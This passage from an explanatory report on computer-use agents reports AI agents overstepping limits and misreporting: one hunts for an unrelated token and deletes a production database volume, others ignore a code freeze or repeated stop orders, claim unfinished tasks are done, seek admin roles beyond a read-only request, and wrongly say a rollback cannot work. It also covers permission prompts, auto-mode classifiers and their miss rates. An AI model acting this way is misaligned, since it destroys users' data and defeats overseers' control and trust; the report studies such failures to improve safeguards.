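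Other command-line failures produced no error. One agent had to change Audacity's default sample format, which affects sound quality. The skills didn't expose that setting, so the agent guessed a plausible setting name and left the real setting unchanged. Another agent added a sphere to a FreeCAD document and gave it the internal name "Planet". The checking program expected "Planet" only as the visible label, with the internal name left at its default, "Sphere". Both values were valid, as in the refund, so no schema would have rejected them. But a user who only wanted a sphere labeled "Planet" might not care about the internal name, so this failure may have been harmless.

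GUI agents fail silently too. One agent had to add three labels to a podcast recording and export them to a text file. It created the labels, went through an export dialog and declared the task done, but the file did not exist. The dialog had appeared and closed as expected, so a person watching might also have been fooled.

Zhou and colleagues examined 80 failed attempts from each of the two leading agents. They attributed 93.8% of the command-line failures to skills that lacked an operation or didn't work as documented. Of the GUI failures, 61.3% came from mishandling a sequence of steps and 38.7% from not finding the right control. These figures don't show how often an agent wrongly claimed success, because the researchers classified those cases by the navigation or workflow error that accompanied them.

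The pass rates don't measure harm either. An attempt that changes nothing and one that deletes a database both count as one failure. Suppose one agent fails 20 of 100 refunds because the server rejects its requests, and another fails two by refunding $2,500 each time instead of $25. The second agent has the better pass rate, 98% against 80%, but its mistakes cost the shop $4,950. The first agent's mistakes lose no money and only add the time needed to finish the refunds. An attempt can also pass despite causing harm, if the checking program doesn't examine what was damaged.

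### Current reliability and side effects on long tasks

GUI agents now do well on short tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) shows Claude Fable 5 completing 86.0% of the tasks in a corrected version of OSWorld, without separate access to an accessibility tree or code. OSWorld scores are imperfect evidence of clicking ability, because the research organization Epoch AI found that about 15% of the original tasks needed only a terminal and about 10% had serious errors.

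OSWorld 2.0 is much harder. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, and many involve several applications. In one, the agent has to file a reimbursement claim using receipts, bank records and an earlier report, while a new email changes what it should claim. Epoch AI describes the benchmark's two scores as binary accuracy, the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes, and a partial score, the average fraction of checkpoints satisfied. An agent could get a high partial score despite a serious error, such as wrongly refunding $2,500 after finding the right order, confirming the late delivery and writing an apology.

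When the benchmark appeared in June 2026, the best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. Scores have risen quickly since then. Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmark results, ranks Claude Fable 5.1 highest, with 41.7% of tasks completed and a partial score of 77.9%. Anthropic reported those figures itself and said it had modified the tasks and grading, so they can't be compared directly with the original results. OpenAI reported a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, but only on the offline part of the benchmark, which *RSIAgent* (2026) describes as 82 of the 108 tasks. In a run by Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark, Claude Opus 5 completed 31.43% of tasks. Even at the highest of these completion rates, the agent left something wrong or unfinished in more than half of the tasks.

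Agents in OSWorld 2.0 could also use code, files and APIs, so it doesn't measure clicking alone either. GPT-5.5 put 78% of its effort into these other methods, while Claude Opus 4.7 split its effort evenly between them and the GUI. Neither agent correctly completed a task that required adding approved purchases to a workbook. GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying data directly and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 stayed closer to the visible interface and kept the workbook intact, but it missed one person's approval of a purchase.

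For some tasks, the researchers also checked for harmful side effects. One agent uploaded a project to GitLab, a code-hosting service, and exposed a secret API key in one of the project's files. Another, with about 398 MB of disk space left, downloaded 372 MB of audio for a mixing task and filled the disk. Checking only the requested result could have missed both problems.

Some agents forced their way past obstacles, including one that repeatedly shut down LibreOffice, an office program, and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. In 216 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, agents bypassed the visible interface in about 33% of tasks and extracted an application's hidden data in about 14%. Bypassing the interface isn't harmful in itself, and a direct edit can be the quickest correct solution, but it can skip a site's confirmation step. These results come from models that have since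 been superseded, and newer ones may behave differently.

Agents put little effort into fixing mistakes, with recovery and repair together making up less than 7% of activity for every model studied. A low figure could simply mean that an agent made few mistakes, but these agents failed most of their tasks and sometimes noticed a problem and submitted the work anyway.

### Checks before and after an action

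One way to catch the wrong refund is to compare each action with the user's request before it takes effect. A common method uses a second model to review the proposed action. *VeriSafe Agent* (2025) argues that such reviews are often inaccurate because the reviewer has to predict what a click will do. The paper presents a system for phone apps that checks actions with formal logic. For the refund, a rule of this kind might be:

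submit refund → payment = P-1042 ∧ amount = 25.00 ∧ currency = USD

The arrow means that the agent may submit the refund only if every condition to its right is true. Before the final tap, the checker would find 2,500.00 in the amount field, block the action and return the failed condition to the agent. In the experiments, such feedback raised an agent's task completion rate by 130% in relative terms, which would take a rate of 20% to 46%. The reviewing models didn't turn any failed tasks into successes.

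A logical check works only if its rule is correct. If a language model misreads the request and writes 2500.00 into the rule, the checker will approve the wrong amount. The checker also needs information about what the screen contains and what the next tap will do. An API makes this easier because the payment and the amount are already named fields in the API request. A proxy between the agent and the API could compare them with the approved refund without interpreting a page.

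Checking the resulting state can catch mistakes that got through. The agent can look up the payment after the refund, or reload the order page, instead of trusting a success message. In GUI vs. CLI, the checking program found no exported label file, although the agent had declared the task done. An agent's own evidence may be unreliable too. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) created WeaveBench, a set of 114 tasks that require both a GUI and commands or code. Its project page lists shortcuts that earn an agent no credit, including synthetic screenshots and hard-coded results. A reviewer who accepted the agent's screenshot could miss such a shortcut, so the check should read the state directly from the application.

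A check after the refund may come too late to recover the money, and the agent can repeat its original misunderstanding when it checks. If the agent thinks the API gives amounts in cents, it will look up the payment, find 2500 and conclude that it refunded $25.00, while the shop's order page would show $2,500.00.

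## Permission prompts in practice: whether users grant only what is needed

A narrow scope limits an agent only if somebody chooses it. A user can connect an agent to a calendar and withhold email, but the same user can also accept every scope on the consent screen, or approve each later request without reading it. Write R(u), as before, for everything user u can do and P(s) for everything scope s permits, and let N be the operations the task needs. The agent's excess authority is then:

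Excess = (R(u) ∩ (P(s₁) ∪ … ∪ P(sₙ))) \ N

The backslash removes from the first set anything that is also in the second. Under least privilege, the excess would be empty. Developers affect the size of the excess when they decide which scopes to offer and request, and users affect it when they write rules and answer permission prompts.

Much of the evidence on users comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files, calls tools and runs shell commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, at the time, Claude Code by default asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. The user could approve the action once, tell Claude Code not to ask again, or write an allow-rule, a line in a settings file that approves a class of actions in advance. A bypass mode turned the prompts off.

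### The rules that Claude Code users write

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code had written at least one rule allowing shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Such a rule can be narrow, such as one that lets the agent run a code formatter without asking.

Many of the rules were much broader. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python or Node, which runs any script it is given. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who had written a rule. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one; in the second, about a quarter of all users did.

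Under the rule `Bash(python:*)`, P(s) includes nearly everything the user's account can do on the computer. The agent can write a Python script that deletes a folder or sends a file to a stranger, then run it. The rule looks more limited than it is because it names a single program.

Users also switched prompts off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

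A broad rule can be reasonable when other safeguards limit the agent. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) includes a settings file that allows every shell command and file edit, but denies web searches, the download programs curl and wget, and access to folders that usually hold passwords and keys. It also turns on a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what commands can reach. The denials alone would be weak protection, since a Python script can download a page without curl. The sandbox is stronger because it applies to whatever the script tries to do. Anthropic's figures don't show how many users with broad rules also had a sandbox.

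### One dangerous command among the routine ones

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. A careful reader would do the same if only 3% of prompts deserved a refusal, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users aren't reading the prompts. To measure attention, researchers need prompts for which the right answer is known.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if approved. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode, in which a classifier, a language model that sorts actions into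 safe and dangerous, replaces the person answering the prompt.

The testers rejected 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also gives the number that only one of the two caught, and the remaining cells follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
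| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Simon Willison noted on his blog that 11% of the study's dangerous commands would still have got past auto mode. Human review would have caught few of those, since adding the testers' rejections to the classifier's raises the total caught only from 937 (89.0%) to 943 (89.6%). The testers rejected 14.6% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, so the commands that were hard for the classifier seem to have been hard for people too.

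Permission fatigue is the decline in attention that comes with answering many prompts. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rejection rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the dangerous commands appeared, so testers who had answered 50 prompts may have differed from the others in ways besides fatigue, such as working faster.

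Fatigue also explains only part of the result. Even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. If they had kept catching dangerous commands at their early rate, they would have caught about 179 instead of 143. Showing fewer prompts would therefore help, but most testers missed the danger before they had much reason to be tired.

The study also gives a rough value for c, the chance that a user who is asked spots the mistake, which OpenAI's tests of its browser agent did not provide. If c were 0.136, an agent that asked 92% of the time would still let through 1 − 0.92 × 0.136, or about 87% of its mistakes. This calculation is only a rough illustration because the two numbers come from different products and different kinds of mistake, but it does show that asking often prevents few mistakes when people rarely refuse.

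### Reasons to discount the comparison

Anthropic ran the study on its own product and published it in the announcement that auto mode would become the default. Outside companies ran other parts of the evaluation, including tests with hidden instructions, but no one has independently replicated the comparison with human reviewers.

The testers also had little reason to be careful. They were working on somebody else's code in an environment where nothing valuable could be lost, and they may have assumed as much. A developer connected to a live customer database might read the prompts more closely. But people who know they are being evaluated sometimes take more care than usual, so the results could be biased in either direction.

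The swapped command was probably easier for the classifier to catch than a real mistake would be. It replaced the text of a routine prompt, so it may have been unrelated to the tester's task, and a classifier that compares each action with the user's request could spot the mismatch. Real agents more often overstep while trying to help. Anthropic had earlier tested a version of auto mode on 52 such actions from its employees' sessions, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 30%.

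In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorized by the user. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes), and the agent decides to force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history. The request is related to the force-push but doesn't authorize it.

Catch rates also leave out false alarms, since a program that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. In a separate sample of 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees, the earlier version blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, which is low enough for ordinary use.

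Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems that customers depend on. If users follow that advice, manual sessions will include more work in which a mistake is serious, which will explain some of the difference.

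Independent evidence supports the claim that people review commands less carefully than code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, did this more often than those who didn't. The survey relied on self-reports, and its sample wasn't representative. Still, the finding fits the way code review works, since developers have to keep working with the finished code, and a command that reads a secret file leaves no trace in it.

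The biggest difficulty in comparing APIs with GUIs is that shell commands aren't scoped API calls. One line of shell can start several programs, and its effect may depend on a script the user hasn't opened. People may well judge a prompt better when it shows the named fields of an API request. Anthropic's study tested neither this nor prompts about clicks.

### Two routes into Gmail

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, offer a more direct comparison because one of the products they examined could reach the same service by both routes. In late May and early June 2026, they tested five commercial agents: the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, the desktop agents Claude Cowork and Codex, and ChatGPT's agent mode, which controlled a remote browser. They set up each agent in a clean environment, looked for permission settings and gave it ordinary tasks under each setting.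 They then revoked its access and checked whether it could still do the tasks.

In ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT accessed Gmail through a connector and required the user's approval for every action covered by a permission. Michael and Roesner found no way to turn these prompts off or approve actions in advance. In agent mode, they found no permission settings for the remote browser. The agent used that browser without approval for actions that would have needed it through the connector, such as accessing Gmail.

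The agent was still supposed to ask before steps such as sending an email, but the user had no setting to make it ask before opening a message, and could keep it out of the mailbox only by staying logged out. The same user could set a permission for the same mailbox when the agent used the connector, but not when it used the browser. This finding describes agent mode, which has since closed.

The connector's prompts also had a drawback, because users had to approve every action and could not approve a harmless class of actions in advance. This produces long runs of prompts, and Anthropic's testers caught the least after such runs.

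Structured access doesn't guarantee that permission settings work as labeled. The Claude chatbot offered three choices for each connector tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected for creating email drafts, Claude sometimes created one without asking. The browser's log showed that the request was labeled `approvalRequired: false`, and when asked why, Claude claimed to have inferred permission from the user's prompt. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. An unapproved draft is a minor problem because nobody receives it, but the same hidden judgment would be worse for a more serious action. Users who wanted a prompt every time had no setting that ensured it.

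The researchers criticize automatic approval that users can't see or control, and the products differed in how much visibility and control they gave. Codex had an explicit setting for automatic review, which was off by default, but it applied to every tool in the session. Claude Cowork let users grant access to a folder but not withdraw it. A new session started without the permission, but an old session kept it when reopened. The only permanent remedies the researchers found were to use the operating system's own controls, where available, or to uninstall the app. All five agents are closed products that change often, so the researchers could observe their behavior but not the rules behind it.

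Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 proposed permission systems, nearly all from research papers. They looked for three qualities: little work for the user, a precise formal definition of what a permission covers, and enforcement by predictable code instead of a model's judgment. None of the 21 had all three. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission after granting it.

One proposal, MiniScope, uses an optimization program to find the smallest set of privileges that a task requires. In the notation above, such a program looks for scopes whose combined permissions include all of N and as little else as possible. This takes the choice away from a hurried user, but the program can only choose among the scopes that the provider offers. With Google Calendar's scopes, even the best choice would leave some excess authority.

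### When the question is in plain language

Shell commands are hard to read, so people might make better permission decisions if an agent asked in ordinary words. Two experiments tested this with everyday tasks.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, recruited 205 people in the United States and excluded two for invalid answers. The participants imagined training a future personal assistant. In 20 scenarios, each participant decided whether tools such as a travel booking service could have particular pieces of data. The options were to always share, share this time, refuse this time or never share. In five of the scenarios, the assistant also asked for data that the task didn't need. Every question included a warning that the agent or its tools might collect too much.

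Only 3.0% of participants never shared unnecessary data, and 90% shared some in at least 15.4% of the requests they saw. Nobody gave exactly the right permissions throughout. Participants also withheld data the agent needed, especially sensitive data. They withheld a needed Social Security number about 46% of the time, which would stop the agent from finishing the task. They unnecessarily shared the name of a Slack workspace, which sounds harmless, in 88.9% of cases.

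When participants recognized that a request was unnecessary, they refused it 62.5% of the time. When they wrongly believed that the task needed the data, they shared it 78.2% of the time. Plain wording helps a person understand what "passport number" means, but not whether a domestic flight booking requires one.

The second experiment comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, whose proxy for checking connector requests came up earlier. In August 2026, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and banking. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

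One group approved or denied every action. In a second, a model let some actions through and sent the rest to the participant. The third group set four standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Automatic review first | Standing rules |
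|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Standing rules gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, the share of unrequested actions that people with rules blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than for people who approved every action individually. It was also 14.5 points lower than for the automatic-review group, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

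Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, leaving most decisions for later. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about, which accounted for 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. Every attempt to read private data that day was unrequested, so "never" would have blocked them all without affecting the task, but only ten of the 35 participants chose it. Participants couldn't have known that every attempt would be unrequested when they wrote the rule, and it was reasonable to keep the choice open.

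It is unclear why participants with rules approved a larger share of the prompts they saw. They may have taken a prompt as a sign that their rule was working. The experiment can't show this, because it compared whole systems and the third group saw prompts only for categories they had set to "ask". Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so that feeling is poor evidence that a permission system protects users.

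People who judged every action still blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones, far more than the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers rejected. The first group's prompts described each action in plain language, with the amount, recipient or data involved. But the session was also short, and seven of 18 actions were suspect, far more than in normal work, and people find problems more easily when they are common. The comparison therefore gives some reason to expect that readable prompts improve decisions, but it can't show by how much.

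### Approving a plan instead of each step

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan comes at a natural pause and describes the work at the level the user thinks about it. A person who would approve an unfamiliar command may notice that a plan to "delete old branches" isn't what they wanted.

The 39% is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because users may reject a plan when they prefer another design or when the agent has misunderstood a detail. Anthropic didn't test whether people would notice dangerous steps hidden in plans. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment whose 48 participants preferred to confirm partway through a task rather than only at the end, which suggests that a single checkpoint may not be enough.

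An approved plan also has to limit what the agent does next. Inside Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. A user who had approved a plan to "upload the report" might not have expected that. If the plan names the operation and the destination, software can check each API request against it and block the upload to the public site. For a GUI agent, the software would first have to determine where a click on "Share" would send the file.

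Permission systems should also relate a refusal to the larger task. After interviewing 18 software practitioners and surveying 115, Salerno and colleagues recommend that these systems distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting the whole approach. Someone who denies a command that publishes a report probably doesn't want the agent to try a different public site next.

### Predicting what the user would allow

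Wu, Yang and colleagues used their participants' answers to build a model that predicts permission decisions. It combines a language model, which is given the user's earlier choices, with a method that finds users who chose similarly. Its predictions matched participants' "always" and "never" decisions 85.1% of the time. This rose to 94.4% for the 25.9% of requests on which the model was most confident, but limiting it to those requests would leave the other 74.1% to the user.

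Participants allowed sharing in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions, so a program that always allowed it would agree with them 69% of the time. Without any history of the user's choices, the model agreed with them 66.9% of the time. A few examples improved this considerably, but across all requests the model still allowed 15.2% of those that participants had refused.

The deeper problem is that the model learns to match users' choices, and the same experiment showed that users regularly share more than a task needs. Even a perfectly accurate model would repeat that over-sharing, without giving the user a pause in which to reconsider. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may result from fatigue. This advice also applies to the suggestion, in the study of standing rules, that a system could turn repeated approvals for one recipient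 into a rule. Under that proposal, the user would confirm the rule first, which is safer but adds another prompt.

### Rules that settle something in advance

A standing rule prevents prompt fatigue only if it is set to "allow" or "never". Neither setting is appealing for a broad category, since "never send anything" blocks useful email and "always send" also permits public posts. Users would find it easier to commit to a rule for one recipient or for purchases under $20. Such rules are easiest to enforce on API requests, which have named fields for details like recipient and price.

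Even a decisive rule works only if software recognizes which requests it covers. The standing-rules study tested the language model its proxy uses to classify tools. In simulations with a "never" rule for each type of action, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced misses to 11% but raised false alarms to 7%. A token without permission to delete avoids this problem because the provider's server refuses deletion requests however the agent's software classifies the tool.

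### Letting a model review the actions

On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend auto mode to most Claude apps on those plans. Anthropic has published measurements of auto mode only in Claude Code, and these don't show how well it will judge a calendar request or a purchase.

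As Anthropic originally described it, auto mode skips review for harmless actions, such as reading files, and for edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and reverse later. A classifier judges most other actions, including shell commands and calls to outside tools. Auto mode also ignores any allow-rule broad enough to run arbitrary code, so scripts are reviewed even if the user has allowed `Bash(python:*)`. Such careless grants therefore have no effect while auto mode is on, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

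The classifier can also catch an agent trying to acquire more authority than it needs. When somebody at Anthropic asked for read-only access to billing data, Claude tried to obtain a cloud role with full administrative control. The classifier compared the role with the request and blocked the action. A person in a hurry could easily have approved it, because the role would also have provided the billing access.

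An automatic reviewer makes its own errors. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work to find the classifier's weaknesses. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use. The study of standing rules also cites AmPermBench, an outside stress test with deliberately ambiguous instructions, in which automated permission systems missed some cases of agents exceeding their authority.

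Handing difficult cases back to a person only partly solves the problem. Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In the simulated day, the reviewing model correctly sent all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them.

Structured actions are also easier for the automatic reviewer to judge. Anthropic's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. This keeps the agent from arguing for a bad action and keeps hostile text in a web page away from the reviewer. The classifier can work this way because a shell command or an API request usually contains enough information to judge it. A click at coordinates (512, 742) doesn't, so a reviewer of clicks would also need the screenshot, which could include text an attacker had placed on the page.

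## Deleted production data: how much damage one action can do

Any reviewer, human or automatic, will sometimes approve a bad action. The damage then depends on how much the action affects and whether anyone can undo it. In three incidents from 2025 and 2026, agents deleted data through commands or API requests, with no attacker involved.

### One request to Railway

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its production data with Railway, a company that hosts applications and databases. On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted that data. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

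The agent was working in staging, a copy of the system for testing changes. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of disk storage. Nobody had asked it to delete anything or given it a credential for doing so. It went looking for one, found a Railway token in a file unrelated to its task, and sent this instruction to Railway's API:

```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
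```

A reviewer could see at once that this request deletes a volume, but would have to look up the ID to learn that the volume held production data. Railway's server accepted the token and immediately deleted the volume, along with the backups that PocketOS kept on it. Crane says the whole episode took nine seconds.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He complains that Railway never warned him the token could do more, and that every Railway token has full authority. But *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway's head of solutions, Mahmoud Abdelwahab, describes four levels of access. An account token reaches everything in the account, a workspace token reaches one workspace, and a project token reaches one project or a single environment within it, such as staging. The fourth level, OAuth, lets outside apps request particular permissions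 from the user. Crane's token was an account token, the broadest kind. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest option gave the token too much access.

The two accounts are closer than they first appear. As Abdelwahab describes them, the first three levels limit where a token works but not which operations it permits there. A token confined to staging could not have deleted the production volume, but a project token for managing PocketOS's production domains apparently could have.

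Someone who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the API had no such delay. A GUI agent could therefore have clicked through every warning on the website and still done less lasting damage.

PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

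Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, and Crane confirmed this on April 27, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* reports that the restoration took less than an hour once Railway's chief executive stepped in. If so, most of the delay came before anyone who could restore the data got involved. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps offsite backups for disasters whether or not customers set up their own, but he doesn't say which copy it used.

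Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to deletions through its API and also waits before deleting backups. It encourages customers to connect agents through its MCP connector, which uses short-lived tokens and lets the user choose which workspaces and projects the agent can access. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project, so Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming that the connector's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue".

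When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence, because the model produced the explanation afterward and it may not describe what led to the action. But similar mistakes have happened elsewhere. Anthropic lists misjudging how far an action's effects reach, such as by mistaking a shared resource for a test one, among the main reasons agents do harm. Its internal incident log also includes an agent that hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens.

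PocketOS had written rules for the agent, and Cursor's instructions prohibited destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. Crane concludes that such rules are only advisory and that enforcement has to come from the API and its tokens.

### A code freeze that existed only in the chat

Replit is a platform where people build apps by telling an agent what they want. In July 2025, on his ninth day of building an app there, the software investor Jason Lemkin found that the agent had deleted the app's live database. According to Tom's Hardware, the database held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software, and had told the agent to make "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission."

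This agent didn't need to search for a credential, because the app, the database and the agent all ran inside Replit, where an agent could change the live app's data while still developing the app. The freeze was an instruction in the conversation, so the database did not block commands that violated it.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, wouldn't work. The Stack quotes Replit's documentation, which lists database changes among the things a rollback reverses. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish blog post, quotes a Fast Company article that credits Replit with the recovery. The agent's answer could have done further harm by leading a user to give up on the data or overwrite it while rebuilding the app.

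Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised Lemkin a refund, NDTV reports. Replit started separating development databases from production databases, improved its rollback system and began work on a planning-only mode, in which the agent can discuss changes without making them. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the separate databases as a beta feature and says developers use the development database by default. According to Replit's current documentation, its newer database system creates production databases when needed as users publish an app.

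With this separation, an agent that ignores a freeze while building an app should damage only test data. PocketOS also had separate staging and production environments, but one token gave access to both. The separation protects live data only if the agent can't obtain the production credential.

A planning mode likewise depends on software to enforce it. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the instruction but then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team later admitted to a critical bug in how planning mode enforced limits.

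### Four messages that didn't stop an agent

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to," but it began deleting messages.

OpenClaw worked through gog, a command-line tool for Google's services. Willison describes Yue's screenshots, in which one command had the comment "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", except for messages on a keep list, and another comment was about looping until everything old was gone. Gog's access can be broad. In a Qualcomm setup guide (2026), users authorize Gmail, Calendar, Drive, contacts, Sheets and Docs in one step. Yue may have set hers up differently, but with the guide's settings, a mistaken cleanup could also have reached her files.

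Yue's instruction to wait disappeared during compaction. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, its context window. When a conversation outgrows the window, the agent's software compacts it by replacing the earlier part with a shorter summary, which may leave things out. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that the window holds the data an agent reads as well as the chat, so a large inbox can fill it.

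*The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) also recounts that Yue had used the same workflow for weeks on a small test inbox. That inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so her test couldn't have exposed the fault, and the safeguard failed only when there was much more to lose.

Yue could watch the agent work, unlike many people who use API agents, because its commands appeared in the chat on her phone. At 6:00 PM, she asked what it was doing. She told it "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. It carried on until she ran to the Mac mini and shut down the processes. PC Gamer (2026) quotes a reply on X claiming that a message containing only the word "stop" would have worked. If that is right, OpenClaw had a stop control, but it required exact wording that a frightened user could easily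 get wrong.

The evidence for this incident is thinner than for the other two. It consists of Yue's posts and screenshots, and PC Gamer raises the possibility that the episode wasn't real. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails. Neither Ahmed nor Tom's Hardware reports how many messages Yue lost or whether she got them back. If the agent only moved them to the trash, she could probably have restored them, because Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days.

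Afterward, the agent saved Yue's rule in a memory file that survives compaction. This makes the rule harder to lose, but it still works only if the model follows it. If Yue had wanted only suggestions, read-only access to the mailbox would have enforced that limit.

### Two thousand pods

Anthropic describes a larger near miss inside the company. During a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (small groups of programs that a computing cluster runs as units). It had also queued deletions that would have ended AI training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode, the automatic reviewer in Claude Code, flagged the commands before they ran.

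In this case, a check outside the agent worked where written instructions had failed in the other cases. However, Anthropic chose the example for a product announcement and doesn't explain what Claude was trying to do or whether the cluster's own permissions would have blocked the commands.

### Speed, batch size and time to stop

A simple formula shows why a mass command can do so much more damage than a series of clicks:

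Harm = actions per second × objects per action × seconds until stopped

The objects could be emails, database records or pods. With invented but plausible numbers, the formula gives these results:

| Agent | Actions per second | Objects per action | Seconds until stopped | Objects affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI agent | 0.2 | 1 | 60 | 12 |
| API agent | 10 | 100 | 60 | 60,000 |
| API agent, one object per request | 10 | 1 | 60 | 600 |

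The first API agent affects 5,000 times as many objects as the GUI agent because it acts 50 times as fast and each action affects 100 times as many objects. The last row shows that a provider can remove most of the difference by accepting only one object per request.

The time it takes to stop an agent includes noticing the problem and making the stop take effect. Suppose an agent like Yue's trashes 20 messages every ten seconds. The agent will have trashed 120 messages if the first order to stop works after one minute, and 480 if the user needs four minutes to reach the computer. Yue noticed quickly, so a reliable stop control would have helped her more than a better view of the agent's work.

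At PocketOS, the agent deleted an entire volume with a single request. Once Railway's server had accepted that request, even a person who reacted within one second would have been too late to stop it, so the incident's nine seconds did not give anyone time to intervene.

Authority also sets a ceiling on the damage, because an agent can't delete what it can't reach. Write N for the number of objects within its reach, a for actions per second, b for objects per action and T for seconds until stopped. Then:

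Objects affected = min(N, a × b × T)

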